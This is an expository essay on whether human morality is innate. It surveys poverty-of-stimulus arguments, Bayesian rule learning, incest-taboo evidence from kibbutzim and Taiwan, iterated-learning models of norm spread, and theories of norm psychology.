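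The timing is a problem for this reply, since researchers have observed the difference in parents of three-year-olds, who have already begun to make the distinction. Prinz presumes that parents start earlier. At a party with four children of about 18 months, he noticed that parents got angry when the children hurt each other but never when they had bad manners. This is only an anecdote, but the claim would be easy to check properly.

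Dwyer could also say that a child who has learned not to bully still has to work out that embezzlement is wrong. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, and that this instruction covers new cases. He asks nativists for an example of a generalisation that children make without enough instruction, and says he knows of none.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects more broadly that children don't have to work out morality alone from scant evidence, because adults correct them, tell them stories and discuss other people's behaviour in front of them. In his view, each generation therefore learns in surroundings that earlier ones have arranged. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes similarly criticises moral psychologists for writing as if development drew only on nature and nurture, leaving out culture.

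These objections work better against Dwyer's example than against Mikhail's. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, a reply to Sripada, Mikhail argues that critics underestimate what children have to learn. Instruction might be enough if children only had to learn commands such as "share your toys". But he thinks even young children have something more like a legal code, with theories of crime, contract and agency that go far beyond anything they have been taught. Children can't learn double effect from explicit lessons if most adults can't state it, but they might pick it up from how adults react. This could happen if parents are angrier with a girl who knocks her brother over to get his toy than with one who knocks him over while running for the door. To show this, researchers would need to record such reactions and find that children's judgments follow them.

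The nearest thing to a deprivation experiment on a child's morality is the case of Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of a forest in France in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, Jean Itard, tested his sense of justice by dragging him towards a dark closet after he had done his lessons well. Victor normally submitted to punishments he had earned, but this time he fought and bit Itard. Itard took this as proof that Victor could feel injustice. But by then Itard had spent a long time training him, partly by punishing him more and more severely for stealing. Prinz adds that even rats can react violently when they expect a reward and get a punishment.

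### How a general learner could find a narrow rule

Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), challenges the premise that no general learner could learn moral rules from the evidence children get. He accepts that people's moral rules are subtle but thinks children can infer them by ordinary statistical reasoning. He relies mainly on the size principle. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that covers the fewest possibilities is the most probable, other things being equal, and its advantage grows with each example that fits.

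May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided one would probably have shown a higher number. The probability of that exact series is (1/6)¹² for the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² for the ten-sided one, so the series is about 460 times more likely with the six-sided die.

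Suppose a girl is working out whether a rule forbids only breaking toys (the narrow rule) or also letting them get broken (the broad rule). The narrow rule forbids 4 possible acts, and the broad rule forbids those 4 and another 4. If adults pick their examples at random from the acts the rule forbids, each of the first 4 has a 1 in 4 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the broad one. Each example of a child breaking a toy therefore favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and five examples favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If the girl thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should be about 97% sure after five such examples that the rule is narrow. A single scolding for letting a toy get broken would show her that the rule is broad.

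Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against those. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that children could use the size principle to learn rules narrower than a utilitarian rule that counts only consequences, even from limited, ambiguous evidence.

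The calculation depends on how adults choose their examples. May says that, judging by everyday experience and recorded conversations, adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But perhaps parents scold children for breaking things because that is easier to notice than letting things break. If so, they would give the same examples whether the rule was narrow or broad, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the girl would learn nothing from the examples about how far the rule extends.

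### Experiments on learning rules

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) describes earlier work in which people saw one example of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by intentionally causing an outcome. From this, they inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. In the toy example, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants may well have expected a narrow rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is learned rather than innate. They think it is an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like that people form from the rules they have already learned. In three studies, they found that people can form such overhypotheses. That makes learning a plausible source of the expectation, though it doesn't show that children start without it.

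Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how people decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island that, in most versions, had two groups of people, with about a third of each group wearing a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each described as breaking a rule. When that group made up 20% of the islanders, participants judged 28% of the time that a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. This rose to 39% when the group made up half the island and 48% when it made up 80%. The size principle predicts such a rise, because four examples from a small minority would be a strange coincidence if the rule covered everyone.

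The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% versions. The seven- and eight-year-olds took group size into account much as adults did. The five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone in both versions, although those who could state the rule in their own words were somewhat sensitive to group size. This counts against Nichols's account if children draw subtle moral distinctions by three or four. In an earlier experiment, though, three- and four-year-olds made a similar inference when someone took blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles. They concluded that the person preferred blue flowers. So children may have the necessary statistical ability by that age, even if they don't yet apply it to rules.

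People were also far more inclusive than the model predicted. After four examples from a 20% minority, an unbiased learner should favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴). Partington and her colleagues conclude that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone, but no single prior fits their results. Adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time in the 20% version, which would require a prior favouring the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1. They did so 48% of the time in the 80% version, which would require a prior of only a little over 2 to 1. Adults seem to respond to the evidence in the right direction but much more weakly than the model does, or else many of them were guessing.

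### The candidate rules are also a prior

Even an ideal Bayesian learner needs a list of rules to choose from. Partington and colleagues point out that if a learner gave every logically possible rule the same prior probability, the size principle would always favour the rule that covered only the examples seen so far. A child scolded for three pinches would decide that only those three pinches were wrong. To generalise, she needs a prior that favours some broader rules. In the island experiment, the model considered only two rules, both chosen by the researchers.

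Nativists object that Nichols assumes much of what he needs to explain. Before a child can compare a rule about causing harm with a rule about allowing it, she needs the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a prohibition. Nichols doesn't claim to explain where she gets them. Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues (2017) build more into their Bayesian learner. It starts with abstract principles for taking other people's interests into account, and learns from examples how much weight to give each principle. This looks a lot like innate principles with settings, except that each setting is a number rather than a choice from a short list.

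But the objection doesn't show that moral rules are innate. Every learner needs some bias, so needing one doesn't show that it is moral. A child who represents what people do and what they intend can use those ideas to predict where her mother is going, as well as to work out whom to blame. Nichols has shown that a learner with these ideas could arrive at the distinction between means and side effects. He hasn't shown that children actually learn it this way, and nativists usually claim only that such learning is unlikely, not impossible. Still, nativists haven't shown that young children have the distinction before they could have learned it. The poverty argument gives good reason to think that children are born prepared to see behaviour in terms of actions and intentions, but little reason to think that they are born with a rule about harming people as a means.

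Better evidence could come from children who grow up with unusual rules. If the expectation that rules forbid only acts comes from experience, children who hear many rules such as "don't let the dog out" should lose it. If it is innate, they should keep expecting new rules to forbid only acts, at least until they have evidence to the contrary. Hauser and his colleagues also point out that people learn a first language quickly and with little teaching, and a second one slowly and with effort, but that nobody has systematically compared how people learn a first and a second moral system.

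A child can also learn a rule without caring about it. She may know that hitting is forbidden and want only to avoid being caught. Nichols thinks people are built to follow rules in general, so that representing a rule in the most basic way already brings some motivation to follow it. If he is right, a child could come to care about a rule she learned entirely from other people, and the innate part would be a readiness to follow rules, whatever they forbid.

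## Innate biases toward particular norms

Most societies restrict incest, violence and what people may eat, though they disagree about which relatives, victims and foods the rules cover. If people could learn any rule equally easily, the world's moral codes would probably have little in common. Sripada explains this pattern with his innate biases model, in which children are born without moral rules and learn those of their society. But they are also born with likes and aversions that make some norms more likely than others to arise, spread and last.

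Dale (2022) defends the model in *The evolution of moral belief*. He thinks people have a general capacity for picking up norms, including trivial ones such as which way to skate around a rink, and innate biases that affect which norms they pick up. He thinks these biases are mostly emotions, such as warmth towards relatives, and contain no idea of what anyone ought to do. A bias may itself be innate content. A girl whose disgust at vomit is unlearned has an innate evaluation, but she still has to learn that guests mustn't vomit at the table.

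Innate biases, unlike fixed innate rules, should produce common themes with varied details, and Dale thinks anthropologists find this pattern. Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete compared 78 cultures and found that taboos apply to meat far more often than to any other food, though the forbidden animals vary. Disgust at spoiled food isn't limited to meat, so Dale infers a specific bias against meat, which is unusually likely to carry disease. He would give up a proposed bias if the theme turned out to be local, like the rule in many Aboriginal Australian cultures against being alone with one's mother-in-law.

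Norms could also share common themes simply because people everywhere have to share food and settle who sleeps with whom. Dale says that there would be no innate bias about food, sex or clothing if some cultures instead had taboos about the colour teal or the hair in one's left eyebrow. But cultures could lack such taboos without any innate bias, because people don't need rules about these things. To show that a bias is at work, researchers need evidence of the bias itself and of its effect on norms.

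### Growing up together

Incest is the most thoroughly studied case. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as young children come to feel a sexual aversion to each other. Evolution could have favoured this aversion because it prevents inbreeding. People can't directly perceive who shares their genes, but children who grow up together are usually siblings, so growing up together is a useful cue. On this hypothesis, people acquire the aversion by growing up together, and only the readiness to acquire it this way is innate.

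In an ordinary family, it's hard to tell whether siblings avoid sexual relationships with each other because they grew up together or because everyone says they must. The kibbutzim, Israel's communal villages, helped separate these explanations. Children there traditionally grew up from birth in groups of about 15 unrelated children of the same age, who ate, slept and showered together and spent at most three hours a day with their parents and siblings. Marriage records showed that members of the same group very rarely married each other. According to Dale, many studies found no romantic relationships within a group, although nobody had told the children that such relationships were incestuous.

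Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, reads the kibbutz evidence differently. He relies on interviews by Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai. A third of the former kibbutz children they interviewed reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Just under half were indifferent, and almost nobody felt aversion. Many said their group did have a norm against romances, and some had kept quiet for fear of embarrassment. Shor and Simchai conclude that people in small, close groups they can't leave suppress their attraction to one another to keep the peace.

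The interviews undermine the claim that no taboo existed. They are weaker evidence about attraction, because someone whose group included seven or eight members of the other sex could be attracted to one and not the rest. To test Westermarck's hypothesis, researchers would have to compare how often people were attracted to members of their group with how often they were attracted to people their age whom they met later.

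Marriages in Taiwan provide better evidence for the hypothesis. Some families adopted an infant girl and raised her with the son she would marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, but he found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction where the husband was at least nine years older. If the couples were unhappy only because adopted brides were poor or badly treated, it is hard to see why the age gap would matter. In *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment*, Wilson defends a version of the hypothesis based on the attachment primates form through care. Growing up together probably reduces attraction, though the result may more often be indifference than disgust.

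### From aversion to taboo

A personal aversion to sex with people you grew up with is not the same as a norm against incest. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1983 that the two apply to different people. If the aversion simply turned into a rule, the rule would forbid sex with anyone you grew up with, whereas the taboo forbids sex with siblings, including a sibling you have never met. Wolf added that the aversion concerns only one's own behaviour. Someone who doesn't want to sleep with her brother has no obvious reason to care whether other people sleep with their siblings.

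Neven Sesardić answered Williams by suggesting that people misread their own aversion. A man who feels no desire for his sister looks for an explanation, and "she is my sister" comes to mind more easily than "we shared a nursery". Cofnas replies that "sister" may be the obvious category only because societies already have rules about sisters. He admits that births are conspicuous, so early humans might have noticed which children had the same mother even without such rules. But Sesardić's answer doesn't address Wolf's problem.

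Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) asked adults from kibbutzim how wrong it would be for other people to have sex within their childhood group. In their first study, the time people had spent living with their own group made no significant difference to their answers. In the second, people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, and those who had lived with their group for longer ranked sex between group members as somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.34). But on average people ranked it 8.86, less wrong than speeding (6.66) and about as wrong as converting to another religion (9.00). Sex between siblings averaged 3.76. Cofnas concludes that these people didn't really consider sex within the group immoral, even though they had spent far more time with their group than with their siblings.

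An earlier survey found that people who grew up with an opposite-sex sibling condemned sibling incest more strongly. Personal aversion may therefore strengthen a taboo people already hold, but the kibbutz results give little reason to think it can create one.

Cofnas thinks it more plausible that people noticed what inbreeding does to children. The anthropologist William Durham examined records from 60 cultures and found that people in 20 of them said incest produces unhealthy offspring. He also found that small populations whose members marry one another tend to have narrower incest rules. Inbreeding is less dangerous in such populations because many harmful genes have already died out. This explanation avoids both problems, since inbreeding harms the children of siblings wherever the siblings grew up, and a small band would have to help support a disabled child whoever the parents were.

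Dale and Cofnas also describe the incest taboo differently. Dale says almost every recorded society has some norm against incest, though some Bedouin groups encourage first cousins to marry while other societies forbid marriage within the tribe. Cofnas replies that many traditional societies had no rule about siblings. For at least 250 years, commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred to marry their siblings, and Zoroastrian religious authorities encouraged such marriages for about 1,500 years. Both descriptions can be true, because a society can forbid some kinds of incest without having a rule about siblings.

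Dale regards Cofnas's reading as a possible alternative but thinks the evidence still favours a bias. He argues that incest taboos mostly apply to genetic relatives, and says he would prefer a cultural explanation if a large share did not. But Cofnas would expect the same pattern if people had noticed the effects of inbreeding, so it doesn't favour a bias over his reading.

Dale could make a better reply from the model itself, which only needs the aversion to make the taboo more likely, not to turn into one. Suppose a village elder notices that the children of siblings are often sickly and proposes a ban. Villagers who don't want to marry their siblings lose nothing by agreeing, so they might accept it more readily than a ban on something they enjoy. Cofnas doubts that desires generally work this way, since societies often make rules against strong desires. All nomadic foragers, for example,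 have norms against some kinds of favouritism towards relatives. So whether feelings help norms last has to be checked against the history of norms.

### Which etiquette rules survived

In *On the genealogy of norms*, Nichols (2002) thinks historians will never learn how norms against harm began, because the norms are too old and there are too many plausible stories. The weak might have invented them to restrain the strong, or a powerful individual might have imposed them on a whim. It is easier to find out why some norms outlast others. Nichols tested the prediction that a norm is more likely to survive if it forbids something people already find upsetting.

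He expected this for two reasons. First, people remember emotional material better in the long run. In one experiment, people shown a list of words recalled the upsetting ones less well than the neutral ones after two minutes, but better after a week. Second, people take emotionally charged norms more seriously. They judged it much worse for a dinner guest to spit in his water glass before drinking from it than to drink his soup from the bowl. They were also more likely to say that the spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it.

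For historical evidence, Nichols used Erasmus's *On Good Manners for Boys*, a 1530 book that went through 130 editions. He took 61 rules from it, choosing passages that mentioned something disgusting and including the rules around them. One person judged whether each rule concerned something likely to cause disgust, especially bodily fluids. Two others judged whether each rule was still part of good manners, and they agreed on 88% of the rules. None of the three knew the purpose of the study or where the rules came from.

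| Rules in Erasmus | Still good manners | No longer part of manners |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid something disgusting | 12 | 1 |
| Not about anything disgusting | 12 | 32 |

In the first group, 92% of the rules survived, compared with 27% in the second. If disgust had no bearing on which rules survived, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 samples. The table omits four rules that permitted disgusting acts, such as catching one's spit in a cloth. Modern manners forbid all four acts.

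One weakness of this result is that the person who rated the rules for disgust had grown up with modern manners. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that stricter manners made Europeans more easily disgusted. If he was right, some of these acts may disgust people today because the rules against them survived. Nichols limits the problem by concentrating on bodily fluids, which seem to disgust people everywhere. Usefulness could also partly explain which rules survived, since rules about spit and vomit help prevent disease while rules about where to put one's knife don't.

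Cofnas's doubts about disgust don't count against Nichols, who claims only that disgust helps to preserve existing rules. Cofnas discusses an experiment in which people were hypnotised to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word. When the word appeared in a story about a harmless student representative, their average rating of his behaviour rose from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale of wrongness. A rating of 14 hardly counts as calling the behaviour wrong, so disgust probably can't make people judge an innocent act immoral.

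Nichols thinks norms against harm have lasted partly for the same reason. Infants become upset when others cry, and by about 18 months children seem to be upset just by knowing that someone is in pain. A child who finds crying unpleasant would remember a rule against hurting people more easily than a rule about hats. But this distress doesn't determine whom a culture allows people to harm. The Aztecs tortured and killed prisoners at public celebrations, and the Hopi, who believed that birds felt pain, let children tie them up and starve them to death. Dale suggests that people have an innate bias against harming members of their own group and that each culture decides who belongs to it.

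### A first draft of morality

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which proposes a set of such biases. In an early version, people are innately prepared to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at events involving suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity or purity. The researchers later added loyalty to one's own group. Cultures build different moralities on these feelings, so one society may treat purity as a religious duty while another hardly moralises it.

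Haidt borrows his definition of innateness from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compares the newborn mind to the first draft of a book. Genes write the draft and experience revises it, so something is innate if it was organised before experience. Like Carruthers's account, this definition allows innate traits to change a great deal.

In 2011, the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that the theory's use of "innate" and "module" is too loose, that its list of foundations looks contrived because other candidates are equally good, and that neuroscientists have not found the brain divided up in the way the theory seems to require. Haidt and his colleague Craig Joseph replied that psychologists don't have to wait for neuroscience before proposing innate structure.

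That reply seems partly fair. Researchers had good evidence of a learning bias in Garcia's rats long before anyone could trace the circuits behind it. But that evidence came from controlled experiments on learning, and no one has similar evidence for a foundation of hierarchy or purity. The theory also leaves unclear whether the first draft contains innate content, such as a disapproval of disrespect, or only a bias towards learning rules about respect quickly. Surveys of adults' moral opinions can't distinguish between these, because years of learning have also shaped those opinions.

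### How a weak bias can become a universal norm

Even weak innate biases can have a large effect on norms, and researchers who study language have worked out why. In iterated learning, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way, like players in a game of telephone. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses what happens when every learner in the chain is Bayesian and has the same prior.

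Their simplest case has two languages, but it works equally well with two norms. Suppose a village forbids either sibling marriage alone (the narrow rule) or both sibling and cousin marriage (the wide rule). Each learner initially gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.6. She then sees how the previous learner reacts to one couple. Half the time the couple are not cousins, and she learns nothing because both rules lead to the same reaction. When they are cousins, the reaction fits the previous learner's rule 95% of the time. She updates her probabilities, adopts a rule and reacts to a couple in front of the next learner.

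The outcome depends on how a learner adopts a rule. One possibility is that she samples, adopting each rule with the probability she gives it after seeing the evidence. Even if the first villager held the wide rule, the chance that a later learner holds the narrow one then rises to 36% after one generation, 50% after two and 59% after five. It settles at 60%, the prior probability of the narrow rule. The first villager's rule enters the chain only once, but the prior affects every learner, so the influence of that first rule gradually disappears. For a single learner who sees plenty of evidence, the evidence outweighs the prior instead.

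If each learner instead maximises, always adopting the rule she thinks more probable, an uninformative reaction always leads her to adopt the narrow rule. A learner whose predecessor held the wide rule then adopts the narrow one 52.5% of the time, while a learner whose predecessor held the narrow rule adopts the wide one only 2.5% of the time. In the long run, about 95% of learners hold the narrow rule. The result is the same for any prior on the narrow rule between 0.5 and 0.95, so an innate leaning of 51 to 49, which would be almost undetectable in a child, would produce a norm that nearly everyone accepted.

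These results depend on several conditions:

- Every learner has the same prior and learns in the same way.
- Each learns from one member of the previous generation. Griffiths and Kalish show that the results also hold in a very large population where each person learns from one random other.
- Learners know how likely each rule is to produce each reaction.
- A chain can get from any rule to any other, through ambiguous evidence or mistakes.
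- No rule spreads because it helps the people or groups who follow it.

Most of these conditions do not hold for real norms. Children learn from many people at once, and in models with several teachers the outcome no longer simply matches the prior. People also differ in their biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes simulations in which learners with different biases shared a chain, and those with the stronger biases influenced the outcome most. Norms can also affect which groups prosper, as Cofnas emphasises.

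The amount of evidence matters too. If only one couple in twenty were uninformative, a chain of maximisers would hold the narrow rule about 67% of the time instead of 95%. Samplers would still end up at the prior, but more slowly. If villagers also reacted inconsistently with their rule only once in a thousand times, the distance from the prior would halve in about 12 generations, or roughly 300 years. Many norms don't last that long, so their details may depend more on local history than on innate bias.

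Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, combined a model with experiments on adults learning artificial languages. They found that weak biases can have strong effects as they build up over repeated transmission, but that the resulting language doesn't simply reflect what learners favour. Nobody has shown whether people sample or maximise when they learn norms. The adults' divided answers in Partington and colleagues' island experiment look more like sampling, but a mixture of confident maximisers could also have produced them.

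Even so, the models undermine a common argument for innate moral rules, which is that if a norm is found in every society, people must be born with it, or at least with a strong pull towards it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* rejects the same inference about grammar. A weak bias may produce a feature found in nearly every language, so the feature's frequency is poor evidence of the bias's strength. Similarly, if a ban on sibling marriage were universal, people might still have only a slight innate leaning towards it.

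Evolution might even keep the bias weak. Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths argued in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007) that cultural transmission can shield the strength of an innate bias from natural selection. If a weak bias already leads nearly everyone to the same language, a child with a stronger one gains nothing. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports two simulations in which genes and languages evolved together. In one, learners could at first acquire only one type of language, and in the other, they started with no preference. Both populations ended up with a very weak bias towards that type, and almost everyone spoke it.

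The bias also doesn't have to be innate or specific to morality. Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior in their model as an innate constraint specific to language, because it stands for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including limited memory and the learner's knowledge of other things. For example, people everywhere have been ill after eating bad meat, so they could each have learned the same prior about meat.

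Researchers could instead look for the bias in individual learners by teaching young children invented norms that are equally simple and equally well enforced. Some norms would forbid harm or contact with something disgusting, and others would forbid something neutral. The researchers would measure how quickly the children learn each norm and how long they remember it. They could then pass the norms along a chain of children, each learning from the last, to test whether small differences in how well one child learns the norms grow larger along the chain.

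## Innate ways of learning values from other people

The people a child learns norms from don't all behave alike, so she needs some way of deciding whom to copy, and evolution may have provided one. For example, an innate tendency to copy the majority favours no particular norm, but it would lead children to pick up whatever most people around them do. Other innate tendencies might lead a child to care about the norms she copies instead of just following them.

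### Whom to copy

Researchers call the tendency to copy the majority a conformity bias. Many animals show this bias when they choose mates or food, but Carruthers thinks people show it in nearly everything. He suggests that evolution might have favoured this because what most people in a society do usually works there, and because small communities tend to look down on anyone who does things differently.

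A conformity bias can change a society quickly. Suppose 60% of the adults in a large village share meat with their neighbours. If each child copies one adult at random, about 60% of the next generation will share too. If each child instead watches three adults and does what most of them do, 65% will share. Sharing rises to 72% in the generation after that and to 97% by the fifth. But if only 40% of adults had shared at the start, sharing would have fallen to 3% by the fifth generation.

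Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others admire. Carruthers illustrates why it is useful with the example of a successful hunter. Observers can't easily tell whether he succeeds because of how he strings his bow, how he walks or what he wears, and he may not know himself, so it makes sense to copy all of it. Carruthers thinks this bias is innate because people apply it so indiscriminately, such as when they wear what a famous athlete wears. But people can overextend a learned habit too. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, offers a simpler explanation for prestige bias in chimpanzees and in children up to about five. High-status individuals are often bigger and louder, and a child who follows other people's gaze will end up looking at them. She thinks at least some prestige bias in adults is a deliberate strategy that people learn from one another.

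### Taking what is common to be right

People can copy what someone does without sharing their values. A further bias, the tendency to see common behaviour as moral, might help connect the two. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which how common a behaviour was consistently affected how moral people judged it to be. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people automatically associate "common" with "moral" and tend to confuse the two when recalling what they have read.

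The pattern also appears in surveys. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified they thought each of eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, was. People tended to rate a behaviour as more justified if they thought it was more frequent. This correlation could arise because people who see nothing wrong with cheating do it themselves and assume that others do too. But Eriksson's group also found that telling people how frequent a behaviour was changed their moral judgments.

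Children also infer how members of a group should behave from how the group usually behaves. Heyes describes a study in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

None of this shows that the bias is innate. A child could learn it from experience, because in most places people obey most rules most of the time, so if everyone does something, that is evidence that it is allowed. The bias doesn't seem specific to morality either, since children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species.

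### From a rule to a value

The best-known theory of how people come to care about their society's rules is norm psychology. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, proposed that people are born with two linked mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for acting on them. Suppose a girl is at a family dinner when her cousin starts eating before their grandmother does. The adults frown, and an uncle takes the boy's plate away. According to the theory, five things then happen in the girl's mind:

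1. The acquisition mechanism identifies the scene as a sign that people here enforce a rule.
2. It infers what the rule is, perhaps that nobody eats before the eldest person.
3. The second mechanism stores the rule, along with whom it applies to and how serious it is to break it.
4. From then on, this mechanism gives her a motive to wait for her grandmother.
5. It also notices when others don't wait, and gives her a motive to punish them.

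Kelly and Stich (2008) add in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* that the first mechanism works automatically, though it may gradually shut down from late adolescence. Both motives are intrinsic, so the girl should want to wait even if she is sure nobody will find out. She may also follow rules that never enter this store. For example, if she keeps away from the stove only because it burns, she has no urge to punish a cousin who touches it.

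The norms a person stores are all learned, but the mechanism that turns a rule into a value is innate. Sripada and Stich think this explains why every known society has norms although their content varies so much, and why children adopt the norms of the society that raises them, whatever their ancestry. Carruthers suggests that evolution would make people care about norms rather than pretend to, because others often see through pretence and pretenders are more likely to break a norm when tempted.

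### Children in eight societies

If people are born with such a system, children everywhere should begin to act on new norms in much the same way, even where the norms differ. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues tested this in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019), with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults. The participants came from Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata in Argentina and Pune in India, and from four smaller-scale populations: the Shuar of Ecuador, the Wichí of Argentina, the people of Tanna in Vanuatu and the Hadza of Tanzania.

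Each participant chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving the other to an absent, anonymous person of about the same age. Beforehand, they watched a video of a local adult talking about the choice. In one version, the adult called sharing right and keeping both rewards wrong. In a second, the adult said the opposite, and in a third, the adult called both options "ok". The adult never made a choice, so participants had no behaviour to copy.

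All the adult participants watched the neutral video. Afterwards, 54% of those in Phoenix shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar and 20% of the Hadza. In seven of the societies, the researchers then showed the adults the other two videos and asked which was more correct. Adults were more likely to have shared if they judged the generous video more correct, and also if more people in their society did. The second result suggests that people follow their society's norms as well as their own opinions. But the adults gave their opinions after deciding whether to share, so some may have been justifying that decision.

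Among children who watched the neutral video, choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about age ten. The researchers tested the other two videos on children in six of the societies. The odds of sharing were about 4.3 times as high after the generous video as after the neutral one, and a little over a third as high after the selfish one. If 30% of children shared after the neutral video, about 65% would share after the generous one and 14% after the selfish one.

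The generous video had a reliable effect from about age six or seven. This effect seemed to grow with age after that, though the evidence was borderline. The effect of the selfish video changed little with age. A model in which children developed alike in every society fitted the data better than one in which they developed differently in each.

The youngest children had understood the videos, since they could take part only if they correctly said which option the adult had called right. *How to become good* reports that they nevertheless went on choosing much as before. So a four-year-old can know a rule without being willing to give up a sweet for it. If Sripada and Stich are right, either these children hadn't yet stored the rule as a norm or their motive to comply was still weak.

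A related study of 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), found that children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and that this behaviour again developed similarly across the societies.

These similarities are what one would expect if the system is innate, but the timing varied somewhat by place. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded to the videos by age four, two to four years earlier than children in the other places. House and colleagues suggest that adults in those two cities may enforce rules more strongly with young children, who then learn to do whatever an adult calls right. If so, following a video could reflect obedience more than an interest in norms.

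### Beliefs that change what people enjoy

Carruthers proposes another way a society's values could become a child's own. He thinks people have an innate system that makes them enjoy and want what they believe is good.

His first evidence is the placebo effect. People who expect a sugar pill to relieve their pain often feel less pain, and the expectation also affects the brain networks that deal with reward and punishment. Similar effects occur outside medicine. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect it to smell of sweat.

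When people have to choose between two things they rated equally, they afterwards like the chosen one more, the rejected one less, or both. The difference can still be detectable three years later. The effect is just as strong when experimenters trick people into thinking they chose something, or have them choose without seeing the options, which suggests that it isn't just a preference the ratings missed. It also appears in people with severe amnesia and in infants in their second year, so it probably doesn't depend on people justifying their choices to themselves.

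Carruthers suggests that people interpret their own choices in the same way as other people's. A girl who sees someone choose one toy over another infers that the chosen toy is better. When she sees herself choose a toy, she also infers that it is better, and this belief makes her like it more. He calls this explanation "currently untested".

His most direct evidence about social values comes from children's attitudes to imaginary groups. Telling children that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" changed their automatic attitudes, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

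In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, V changes only through the learner's own trials. If Carruthers is right, an adult's remark can change V before the child has tried anything. This would give her a head start, as innate content does, but her society would determine its direction. Rewards such as approval could then strengthen the value. The system would work for norms too, because a child who learns that she mustn't do something has learned that it is bad to do.

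Carruthers also asks why evolution would let beliefs distort people's sense of what is good for them, when beliefs have so little effect on what people see. He answers that the true value of a thing is often hard to discover. Many nutritious foods taste bad at first, and some habits bring benefits only after years, so it can be wise to trust what the community already values.

The evidence is strongest for brief changes in enjoyment and weakest for lasting concern. A placebo changes how much something hurts, but people already disliked pain. It would be stronger evidence if telling a child that a stranger's welfare matters led the child to give something up for that stranger years later.

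Carruthers doubts whether his proposal counts as nativist, because the system works on values of every kind. It would also count against nativism if the effects were a by-product of general intelligence, but he would then expect more intelligent people to show stronger placebo effects, and he knows of no evidence that they do. This argument is weak unless researchers have looked carefully for the connection.

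### A norm psychology that children learn

Heyes thinks that people learn even the mental mechanisms they use to handle norms. In her view, children build these mechanisms out of general abilities, with help from the people around them. She uses the term "cognitive gadget" for a way of thinking that people pass on like this. Reading shows that such gadgets are possible, because reading is important in many societies but was invented too recently to have its own innate mechanism.

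She describes two stages. At first, children learn norms the same way they learn anything else. A child who hands over a toy gets a hug, and after enough hugs, giving feels good even without one. Children also find familiar behaviour pleasant and surprising behaviour unpleasant, so they are friendlier to people who act in the usual way, which unintentionally rewards those people for conforming. Later, mostly from middle childhood, children start to understand that people expect certain things of them. Through conversation they learn to think about what people must and may do, and to feel guilt and indignation.

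Children can learn values without adults deliberately teaching them. *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) distinguishes learning about people from learning from them. A boy who discovers that hitting his sister makes his father shout has learned something about his father. If he comes to disapprove of hitting because his father does, he has learned from him, even if his father was only "leaking" disapproval through his tone of voice.

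Heyes also argues that the usual evidence for innate norm psychology is weak. Societies face similar problems, so each could have invented norms for itself. Experiments with money may exaggerate people's urge to punish, because the experimenter is always watching. In everyday life, people seldom accept a loss to punish a stranger who has wronged someone else.

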